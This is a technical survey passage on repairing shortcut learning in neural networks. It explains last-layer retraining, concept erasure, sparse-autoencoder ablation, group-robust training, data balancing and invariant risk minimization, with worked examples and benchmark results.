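The test for unknown signals is also stricter than the usual conditions for SpRAy or Domino, because those methods search whole datasets that normally include images with the signal. No comparable miss rates are available for sparse autoencoders on planted shortcuts, so finding no shortcut among their features is weak evidence that the network has none.

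## Removing a spurious feature from a trained network

The repair for a known spurious feature that takes the least compute is to replace the network's last layer, which turns the final representation into an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 as Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It can work when a network has encoded the core feature, as theirs had encoded the birds, but gives the spurious one too much weight.

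### Retraining the last layer

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, (core, spurious), each +1 or −1, and the network answers with the sign of their weighted sum. Training has produced the weights (1, 3):

| Example, with label +1 | Sum with weights (1, 3) | Sum with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: (+1, +1) | 4, right | 1, right |
| Minority: (+1, −1) | −2, wrong | 1, right |

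The second weight grew because the spurious number usually matches the label in the training data. It would not grow if the two matched only half the time. DFR therefore replaces the last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small set in which every group is equally common, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the validation data. They kept all of the smallest group, drew equally many examples from each of the others, and averaged the weights from ten such draws. They tested DFR on Waterbirds, on hair colour in CelebA, and on two text datasets. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" go with the label "contradiction", and in CivilComments, mentions of groups such as Muslims or women may influence whether a network calls a comment toxic. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

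| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

These results were competitive with methods that retrain the whole network using group labels for every training example. The average fell because most examples come from the majority groups, where the shortcut works.

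Balanced groups in the new data seem to be essential. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no advantage over ordinary training when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reusing training images worked less well than using held-out ones. One likely reason is that the network has already fitted the minority images it was trained on, so they are a poor guide to how it represents new ones.

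DFR also fails if the core feature is missing from the last representation. The XOR theory predicts this when exceptions to the shortcut are very rare. It can also happen when a network computes a useful feature in an early layer and discards it later. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

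Kirichenko and colleagues' own experiment on shape and texture shows that retraining only the last layer can leave much of a network's reliance on texture in place. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified images by shape in 21.4% of cases when shape and texture conflicted. Retraining the last layer on images without their normal texture raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the entire network on such images gave 81.4%.

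*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tested whitening, a remedy that needs no balanced data. Whitening rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction, much as the spectral regularizer does during contrastive training. Whitening before fitting the last layer significantly improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. It appears to work by reducing reliance on simple features, which are not always the spurious ones.

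### Erasing a concept from the representation

DFR does not remove the spurious feature from the representation. When Le and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on skin lesions, accuracy on malignant lesions with a coloured patch rose from 37% to 71%, but the neurons' average spurious score only fell from 0.40 to 0.39. The new layer only combines the neurons differently, so another classifier trained on the same representation could learn the same shortcut.

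Concept erasure changes the representation itself. The simplest version is the ablation described earlier, a projection that removes one direction:

x′ = x − (x·v)v

Here v is a unit vector, and x·v is the component of x along v. Removing this component makes x′·v zero for every input, so a classifier that uses only the direction v can learn nothing from it.

#### Why one projection may not suffice

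Researchers often take v from a linear probe, but removing the probe's direction may not remove every difference between the groups. Suppose, with made-up values, that two activations average (1, 1) in biographies of women and (−1, −1) in biographies of men, with noise of variance 1 in the first activation and 7 in the second. The best linear classifier has weights (7, 1), since the first activation is less noisy. Projecting out that direction still leaves different averages, (−0.12, 0.84) for women and (0.12, −0.84) for men. If the noise is normally distributed and the groups are equally large, the best linear classifier labels 86% of biographies correctly before the projection, and a new one fitted afterwards labels 63% correctly.

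*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduces iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes a concept from a representation over several rounds. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects out the direction it uses. The process stops when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value. The paper used INLP to remove gender from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from data reduced accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced it only to 80.7%.

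Every round removes a dimension and anything useful in it. In the two-activation example, a second round would leave nothing. Projecting out (1, 1), the difference between the group averages, avoids this because it makes the averages equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection protected word embeddings against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the remaining space less.

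#### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", proves that if the average representation is the same for every value of a concept, no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including cross-entropy, and the converse is also true. The guarantee only covers expected loss, and according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a linear score can still rank examples by the concept better than chance.

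Of all the linear edits that equalise the averages, LEACE makes the smallest change to the representation, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation, and W is the whitening transformation. P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. In the two-activation example, the formula reduces to

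r(x) = x − (1, 1)·(7x₁ + x₂)/8.

LEACE measures the concept with the best classifier's weights, (7, 1), but subtracts it along the difference between the averages, (1, 1). The mean squared change is 3.75, compared with 6 for a plain projection along (1, 1).

LEACE removes fewer dimensions than INLP, and the difference is greater for concepts with many values. To erase 18 parts of speech from a layer of the language model BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some linear information about them, while LEACE removed 17.

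#### What erasure leaves behind

*LEACE* also reports a test on biographies, where a classifier predicts a person's profession from BERT's representation of their biography. The measure of bias is the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognises members of a profession, combined over all professions. Erasing gender reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the representations with gender erased raised accuracy to 78.1%, but also raised the gap to 0.158.

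A likely reason is that the guarantee applies to the dataset as a whole and not within each profession. The made-up bird network shows how a concept can survive this way. In the biased picture collection used earlier to estimate the water direction, the average representations of water and land scenes differ by (3.10, 3.80), which includes part of the bird direction. If both kinds of scene are equally common, LEACE moves every water scene back by half this difference and every land scene forward by half:

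| Image | Before | After LEACE | 2b − a before | 2b − a after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | (1, 1) | (2.55, 2.90) | 1 | 3.25 |
| Landbird on water | (5, 3) | (3.45, 1.10) | 1 | −1.25 |
| Waterbird on land | (0, 3) | (1.55, 4.90) | 6 | 8.25 |
| Waterbird on water | (4, 5) | (2.45, 3.10) | 6 | 3.75 |

Water and land scenes now both average (2.5, 3.0), as the guarantee requires. But among landbirds, 2b − a now separates the backgrounds perfectly, although it did not depend on the background before erasure. The erasure has also damaged the core feature, because the two majority groups were 5 apart on 2b − a and are now only 0.5 apart. With four equally common groups, the erased direction would have been (4, 2), and the values of 2b − a would have stayed at 1 and 6. Erasure therefore works best on balanced data, as DFR does.

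Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, so for the biographies they trained the classifier in each round of INLP within a single, randomly chosen profession. The gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) addresses the damage to the core feature with a variant of LEACE that keeps the representation's covariance with the task label unchanged. This variant tended to preserve both average and worst-group accuracy better when the concept and the task were strongly correlated.

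A nonlinear classifier can recover much more than a linear one. After INLP had reduced linear classifiers' accuracy at identifying gender from word embeddings to 49.3%, a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Making the groups' average activations equal does not prevent this. If one group's activation is always 0 and the other's is −1 or +1 equally often, both average zero, but the absolute value tells them apart. *MANCE* (2026) adds a step that removes differences in covariance as well as in averages. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) makes the concept steadily harder to recover by keeping fewer dimensions, which also leaves fewer for other information. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

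This matters most for erasure in early layers, because the layers that follow are nonlinear. One response is to apply LEACE to every layer in turn. Doing this for parts of speech in a language model with 7 billion parameters raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. A cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, and *LEACE* attributes the difference to collateral damage. A researcher using only the cruder eraser would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

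### Letting a person choose what to ablate

DFR requires examples that break the correlation, and erasure requires labels for the concept. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, proposed a method that requires neither, which they call SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). It has four steps:

1. Rewrite the activations as sparse autoencoder features, and estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's output. The effect of feature a on a measure m is m with a set to zero, minus m as it was. Calculating this separately for thousands of features would take too long, so the researchers approximate it from gradients.
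2. Have a person inspect the features with the largest effects, using the texts that activate each one most, and judge whether each is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data to recover lost accuracy.

They tested SHIFT on biographies, using a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. The researchers found 67 influential features and judged 55 to be irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated words. They then measured accuracy, in per cent, on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

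| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

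The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. Concept bottleneck probing is an existing method that gives the classifier only a text's similarity to a list of named concepts.

Ablating neurons worked much worse than ablating autoencoder features, even with gender labels to choose the neurons. Marks and colleagues could not run SHIFT itself on neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Retraining on the biased data did not restore the reliance on gender, whereas refitting after LEACE did, though the two experiments used different models and measures.

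The result is impressive for a method that uses no examples of male nurses. But it comes from one small model, two professions and a spurious feature that is easy to recognise in text. The researchers also did the judging themselves, knowing that gender was the planted feature, so the experiment does not show how well someone without that knowledge would do. The autoencoders fail to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, and this part remains uninterpreted. Autoencoders can also merge correlated features, which a person would then have to keep or discard together.

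*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, automates the second step. It selects the features that contribute most to a probe for the spurious feature, and scores the result as

S = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

Marks and colleagues' figures for profession would give SHIFT without retraining a score of (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The automatic version makes autoencoders easier to compare, but it loses SHIFT's main advantage because its probe needs labels for the spurious feature.

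### When core and spurious features share neurons

Deleting neurons removes a spurious feature cleanly only if those neurons encode nothing else. Suppose one neuron computes core + spurious and another computes core − spurious. Deleting either leaves a mixture of the two features, and deleting both loses the core feature. A linear transformation can separate the features, because half the sum of the two neurons is exactly the core feature.

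Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both approaches on Waterbirds in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023). They used networks already trained on other photographs and fitted only a linear classifier. They assumed full knowledge of the spurious feature, using a background label and an outline of the bird for every training image. For each neuron, they calculated how much more it responded to an average bird pixel than to an average background pixel, and they kept the neurons with the largest differences.

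On ResNet-50, keeping the best 100 of 2,048 neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. A classifier trained on the same representation with balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%, so keeping the best neurons achieved only about a third of that gain. On DINOv2, a vision transformer, keeping only the neurons that responded most to birds made the results worse, probably because few of its neurons respond mainly to the bird or mainly to the background.

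To fix this, they used a linear autoencoder that divides the representation into three parts. One part has to predict the bird, another has to predict the background, and the third holds whatever else is needed to reconstruct the original representation. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the first two. They repeated minority images during training until all four groups were equally common, because the penalty would otherwise have worked against a real correlation between bird and background.

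A classifier trained only on the bird part reached 78.7% accuracy on its worst group. Keeping only the 20 directions along which that part varied most raised this to 81.7%, close to the classifier trained with balanced backgrounds. The same step on the original representation lowered accuracy to 51.3%, because its main directions usually include the background. Because the autoencoder is linear, the final classifier could have been fitted directly to the original representation. The autoencoder helps by steering the fit away from the background, which requires group labels for the whole training set.

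Later work confirms that entanglement between spurious and useful features limits removal. Le and colleagues searched a trained ResNet-18 for connections that could be removed, using skin lesion data that excluded benign lesions with a patch. In the pruned network, the patch made almost no difference to accuracy within either class. But accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, so the removed connections had also carried information about malignancy. Excluding those benign images should, if anything, have made the network more likely to classify lesions as malignant, which strengthens this interpretation. Similarly, removing too many of CLIP's text-sensitive feature maps reduced its accuracy on ordinary images.

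How entangled core and spurious features are depends on the layer. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) argues that DFR often has to keep or drop them together, because the network averages each feature map over the whole image before the last layer. Before this averaging, a bird and its background occupy different places on the map. The paper therefore replaces the average with a retrained attention step that can weight some places more than others. This should help with backgrounds and patches but not with camera traces, which cover the whole image.

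Pruning throughout the network can also remove more of a spurious feature than deleting neurons from the last layer. Le and colleagues applied PruSC, a method that learns which connections to cut, to the ResNet-18 trained on skin lesions. PruSC removed 48% of the network and raised worst-group accuracy to 73%, about the same as DFR. It also lowered the average spurious score from 0.40 to 0.18, whereas DFR left the score almost unchanged. Worst-group accuracy therefore cannot be used to tell whether a repair has removed a spurious feature or only reduced its weight in the answer.

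### What each method requires and costs

| Method | What it requires | Effect on bias or worst group | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Group labels for a small held-out set | Waterbirds worst group 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| INLP | Concept labels, plus task labels if applied within classes | Gender gap 0.184 → 0.095 | 80.9% → 75.2% |
| LEACE | Concept labels | Gender gap 0.198 → 0.084, or 0.158 after refitting | 79.3% → 77.3%, or 78.1% |
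| SHIFT | Sparse autoencoders and a person's judgement | Biographies worst group 24.4% → 76.0%, or 89.0% after retraining | 61.9% → 88.5%, or 93.1% |
| Linear autoencoder | Group labels for the whole training set | Waterbirds worst group 60.2% → 81.7% | 83.1% → 93.9% |

The figures in the last column can't be compared across methods because the test data differ. DFR's average gives most of the weight to groups in which the spurious feature predicts the answer, so losing that feature lowers the average. SHIFT and the linear autoencoder were tested on data in which the feature no longer predicts the answer, so removing it raises average accuracy. DFR's kind of average is more relevant if the correlation is expected to hold where the network will be used.

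If a few hundred labelled examples include enough from the minority groups, DFR is the obvious first choice because it takes little compute and has only one setting to tune. Erasure makes more sense when many people will train linear classifiers on the same representation, provided the erasure data are balanced. SHIFT is the only one of these methods designed for data with no exceptions to the shortcut, but it requires training sparse autoencoders for the network first.

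## Changing the training data and the weight given to each example

The repairs described so far start from a trained network. Other methods change the training itself, beginning with how much each mistake counts. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, which can be written as a sum over groups:

L = sum over groups g of (n_g / n) · L_g

Here n_g is the number of examples in group g, n is the total, and L_g is the group's average loss. On Waterbirds, n_g/n is 0.730 for landbirds on land and 0.012 for waterbirds on land. Cutting the loss on waterbirds on land from 1.5 to 0.5 lowers L by 0.012, about as much as cutting the loss on landbirds on land by just 0.016. Ordinary training can therefore leave large errors on the smallest group if relying on the background helps even slightly with the largest.

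### Minimising the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimises the largest group loss instead of the average:

minimise over θ: the maximum over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights. Sagawa and colleagues found that training could become unstable if each step simply picked the group with the highest loss. Their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for every group and shifts these weights gradually:

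q_g ← q_g · exp(η·L_g) / (sum over all groups h of q_h · exp(η·L_h))

θ ← θ − α · (sum over g of q_g · ∇L_g)

The step sizes η and α control how fast the group weights and the network change, respectively. In practice, the algorithm uses small batches of examples, and training takes less than 5% longer than usual. Here is one round with made-up losses for a network that relies mostly on the background. Every q_g starts at 0.25, and η = 1.

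| Group | Weight in ordinary training | Loss | exp(loss) | New weight q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.730 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Landbird on water | 0.038 | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.24 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.012 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.49 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.220 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.15 |

Waterbirds on land now count about 42 times as much as in ordinary training. A second round with the same losses would raise their weight to 0.72. As the network improves on them, their loss falls and the weight shifts to whichever group then has the highest loss.

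Group DRO often makes little difference if the network can fit every training example, because all the group losses are then close to zero. With standard settings on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% for both Group DRO and ordinary training. With early stopping, which kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, Group DRO reached 88.3% on CelebA, 86.0% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 25.0%, 6.7% and 66.0% for ordinary training. When a network cannot fit every example, ordinary training concentrates the errors in the small groups.

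Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. In one Waterbirds network trained with Group DRO, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The best value of C raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

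### How much plain balancing achieves

A simpler approach is to give the groups equal weight from the start. Reweighting draws examples from every group equally often, so on Waterbirds each waterbird on land appears about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods with Group DRO. They tried 50 random settings for each method and dataset and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, were:

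| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO gains 7.0 points over ordinary training on average, compared with 5.3 for subsampling and 4.9 for reweighting. Group DRO's whole advantage comes from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2%, while reweighting and Group DRO both average 81.3%.

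Negation words appear in only 7% of MultiNLI's training examples, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling leaves 9,126 of the 206,175 examples, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that losing so much data cancels out the benefit of balancing.

Training with fixed weights can also fail to find the Group DRO solution. Suppose training can end in one of three networks, whose losses on two groups are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third is the Group DRO solution because its largest loss is 0.6, while the largest loss of each of the others is 1. But for any fixed weights that add up to 1, the third network has a weighted loss of 0.6 and one of the first two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so the third never minimises the weighted loss. Sagawa and colleagues use a similar example to show that the two methods are not equivalent when the loss is non-convex, as it is for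 neural networks.

Ordinary training does much better on Waterbirds here than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured with standard settings. Much of the difference appears to come from choosing better settings, which requires group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 14.9 for Group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. Using group labels for validation therefore improved worst-group accuracy about twice as much as switching from ordinary training to Group DRO.

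Subsampling is less sensitive than reweighting to early stopping and the penalty on large model weights. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, logistic regression without regularization converges to the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends on the examples closest to it, not on how the examples are weighted, so reweighting has no effect in the long run. Subsampling can move the boundary because it removes examples. Deep networks behaved similarly. Without early stopping or a strong penalty on large model weights, reweighting lost 12 points, Group DRO 10.3 and subsampling 1.5.

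*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that making networks larger increased worst-group error with reweighting but reduced it with subsampling. On CelebA, a large network trained on subsampled data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small network trained with reweighting, although their average errors were almost equal.

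When group labels are available, subsampling is a sensible first choice unless the smallest group is too small to train on. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, the median time per epoch was 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 minutes with Group DRO.

### Upweighting the first network's mistakes

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by using a first network's errors to find examples that are likely to belong to minority groups. They train the network for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data) and collect the training examples it misclassifies in an error set, E. They then train a second network with the loss

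λ · (sum of losses over E) + (sum of losses over all other examples)

With λ = 50, for instance, each example in E counts as 50 copies.

The method assumes that the first network relies on the shortcut, so that its errors fall mainly on the minority groups. This is plausible when the spurious feature is easier to learn, since networks tend to learn easy features first. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land (87.5%). The second network's worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 91.4% for Group DRO. Over four datasets, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO.

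But minority examples make up less than half of the error set. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that it had about 260 images, roughly 53% of them waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassifies these images because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them from the error set reduced worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit probably comes from balancing the classes.

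Idrissi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Reweighting only the classes, which requires no group labels in training, averaged 76.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 74.1% for Just Train Twice and 73.5% for ordinary training. However, Idrissi and colleagues got lower scores for Just Train Twice than Liu and colleagues did on all four datasets, so their search may have missed the method's best settings.

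On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and lower when it trained for far fewer or far more. A network that stops too early has not yet learned to rely on the shortcut, and one that trains too long fits the minority images and no longer misclassifies them. Mislabelled examples can also enter the error set and receive extra weight. The method cannot find minority examples if the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut.

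Just Train Twice also needs group labels for validation. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. But a small labelled set can be enough. On Waterbirds, it still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many.

### Looking for relationships that stay the same

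In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) instead use information about which examples were collected under the same conditions. They call each such group of examples an environment. Suppose 80% of the cows in photographs from one country stand in green pastures, compared with 90% in photographs from another. The link between cows and pasture varies between the two countries, but the shape of a cow is a reliable clue in both. The common practice of shuffling all the photographs together discards the information about which country each came from.

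Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) looks for a representation, Φ, for which the same classifier, w, is the best one in every environment:

minimise the sum over environments e of R_e(w∘Φ), where w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) in every e

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying w to the representation. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three quantities. A cause, x1, has variance s. The target is y = x1 + noise of variance s, and an effect of the target is x2 = y + noise of variance 1. The best coefficients for predicting y in two environments are:

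| Inputs used | s = 10 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.091 for x1, 0.909 for x2 | 0.048 for x1, 0.952 for x2 |

In these environments, x2 predicts y with a mean squared error of about 1, compared with 10 or 20 for x1. A model trained in the ordinary way therefore relies on x2, and its predictions fail wherever x2 relates to y differently. IRM favours x1 because only x1's coefficient is the same in both environments.

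Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself, fixes w at 1, and adds a penalty:

minimise the sum over e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1‖² ]

The slope is nonzero in any environment where scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the loss. With squared error, the predictor x1 has a slope of zero in both environments. The best multiple of x2 for the pooled data, 0.968·x2, has slopes of 0.62 and −0.62, so the penalty is 0.78·λ.

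This penalty tests only whether rescaling the predictor's output would reduce its error. Suppose a predictor outputs 1 and 2 equally often. In one environment, the average values of y for these outputs are 1 and 2, and in another they are 1.4 and 1.8. The relationship between output and y has changed, but the penalty is zero in both environments. In the first, the average errors are zero, and in the second, they cancel when multiplied by the outputs: 1 × (−0.4) + 2 × 0.2 = 0. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) therefore defines invariance separately for different classes of w, including one where w can only be a number.

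IRMv1 also measures the loss on the training examples, not on the population they come from. A large network can fit them all using any mixture of core and spurious features. The loss and its slope are then both close to zero, so the penalty has almost no effect and IRM behaves like ordinary training. Unregularized Group DRO has the same weakness.

The penalty also cannot detect spurious features where there are no training data. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that uses features of the environment but has a small penalty during training. That small penalty offers little protection in a new environment far from all the training environments. The correlation between the spurious feature and the label must also differ between training environments. If 80% of cows stood in pastures in both countries, IRM would not favour the cow over the pasture.

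### Changing the images

Editing the training data can remove a correlation without discarding examples. A counterfactual pair is an image and a copy that differs only in the spurious feature. If every Waterbirds image had a copy with the other background, each background would appear with 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so the background would no longer help predict the bird. Making such pairs requires knowing the spurious feature and changing it without altering anything else.

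Some methods combine or generate images instead. Ye and colleagues describe LISA, which blends images with the same label from different domains, or images with different labels from the same domain. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, mention a 2024 method by Weng and colleagues that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce training images without the shortcut. Stojnić and colleagues found that generated images can carry camera traces, which could themselves become a shortcut if they were more common in one class.

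Masking hides the whole background. This worked for Kirichenko and colleagues, who showed birds against grey, but anyone using a network trained this way must also remove the background from every new image.

Collecting more data from the same sources does little to fix the imbalance, because each group keeps the same share of the average loss. Adding more varied sources helps if the spurious feature relates to the label differently in each, but it can also create a shortcut. This happened in Kauffmann and colleagues' X-ray data, where all the scans from one hospital were negative.

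#### Masking what the network relies on

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, use a network's own explanations to decide which parts of an image to edit. They want a network that recognises a swan by its head to learn the neck and wings too. For each training image, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a competing class at random from those the network considers most likely, such as "coot" for a picture of a goose.
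2. Divide the image into regions and add them one at a time to a set. At each step, choose the region that most increases a score, which is high when removing the set favours "coot" and when the set alone still indicates "goose".
3. Weaken the selected regions by filling them with a mixture of blur, coarse detail and average colour. Keep the edited image only if the network's preference for "goose" is weaker but "goose" is still its answer.
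4. Train on the original and the edited image, both with the label "goose".

They tested the method on photographs from ImageNet, on artistic versions of the same kinds of objects (ImageNet-R) and on sketches. These are the accuracies, in per cent, before and after adding the edited images:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 71.4 → 77.1 | 31.6 → 49.7 | 33.9 → 38.0 |
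| ViT-B/16 | 79.0 → 81.5 | 37.1 → 40.8 | 25.1 → 26.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.0 → 78.9 | 36.8 → 38.4 | 25.7 → 26.8 |

The largest gain was 18.0 points, for CLIP on ImageNet-R. Choosing regions by the counterfactual search added 3.1 points, and the special way of filling them added the other 14.9. Using the same filling on random regions would show how much the search contributes to that result. Training took 1.54 times as long as usual.

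These tests measure robustness to changes of style, not performance on minority groups. The method weakens whichever feature the network relies on most, core or spurious. If a network recognises a waterbird by its body, weakening the body while the water still predicts the label could make the network rely more on the water. Other repairs can also strengthen a different shortcut, a general problem discussed later with the measurement of robustness.

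#### Directing a robot's attention

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned robot models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Copying demonstrations trains a model to make the right movements but does not specify which objects those movements should depend on. The researchers first trained a small network on images in which people had marked the robot and the relevant objects. This network outputs a mask with values near 1 for relevant regions and near 0 elsewhere.

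The robot model still receives the original images. Fine-tuning adds a second loss that compares the model's attention to each part of the image with the mask. Both are scaled to add up to 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between them. Suppose an image has four parts and only the first two are relevant. The target is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and if the model's attention is (0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4), the loss is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.5. When the gradient of this loss conflicts with that of the movement loss, the method removes the conflicting part. The robot does not need the mask network after training.

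In simulation, Sun and colleagues tested four models on eight tasks, with and without irrelevant objects on the table. Success with these distractors improved for every model and task. For π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, the averages were:

| Setting | Ordinary fine-tuning | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar scenes | 83% | 88% |
| Simulation, distractors | 41% | 71% |
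| Real robot, familiar scenes | 60% | 69% |
| Real robot, distractors or changed scene | 27% | 53% |

The real-robot results cover five tasks, with 30 attempts per task in each setting. That is too few to be confident about the smaller differences, such as 47% against 57% for folding cloth with socks on the table, but the increase across all five tasks, from 40 to 80 successes in 150 attempts, is substantial.

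The model's attention also matched human-made masks much better, with an overlap score of 0.93 instead of 0.17 in familiar simulated scenes. This match is weak evidence that the model uses the right objects, because the training loss directly rewards it, and the success rates with distractors are better evidence. The method's main drawback is that it needs human annotation, and it could fail on objects unlike those in the annotated images.

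### Better answers without less memorisation

Most of these methods can change the whole network, but higher worst-group accuracy does not show that its representation has improved. Chen and colleagues kept CLIP's image encoder frozen, so their gains for CLIP came entirely from the classifier. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trained the feature extractor and the classifier on separate parts of the training data, and the results compared favourably with Group DRO and Just Train Twice. Like the results of last-layer retraining, this suggests that a better decision rule can provide much of the benefit of robust training, even if the representation stays the same.

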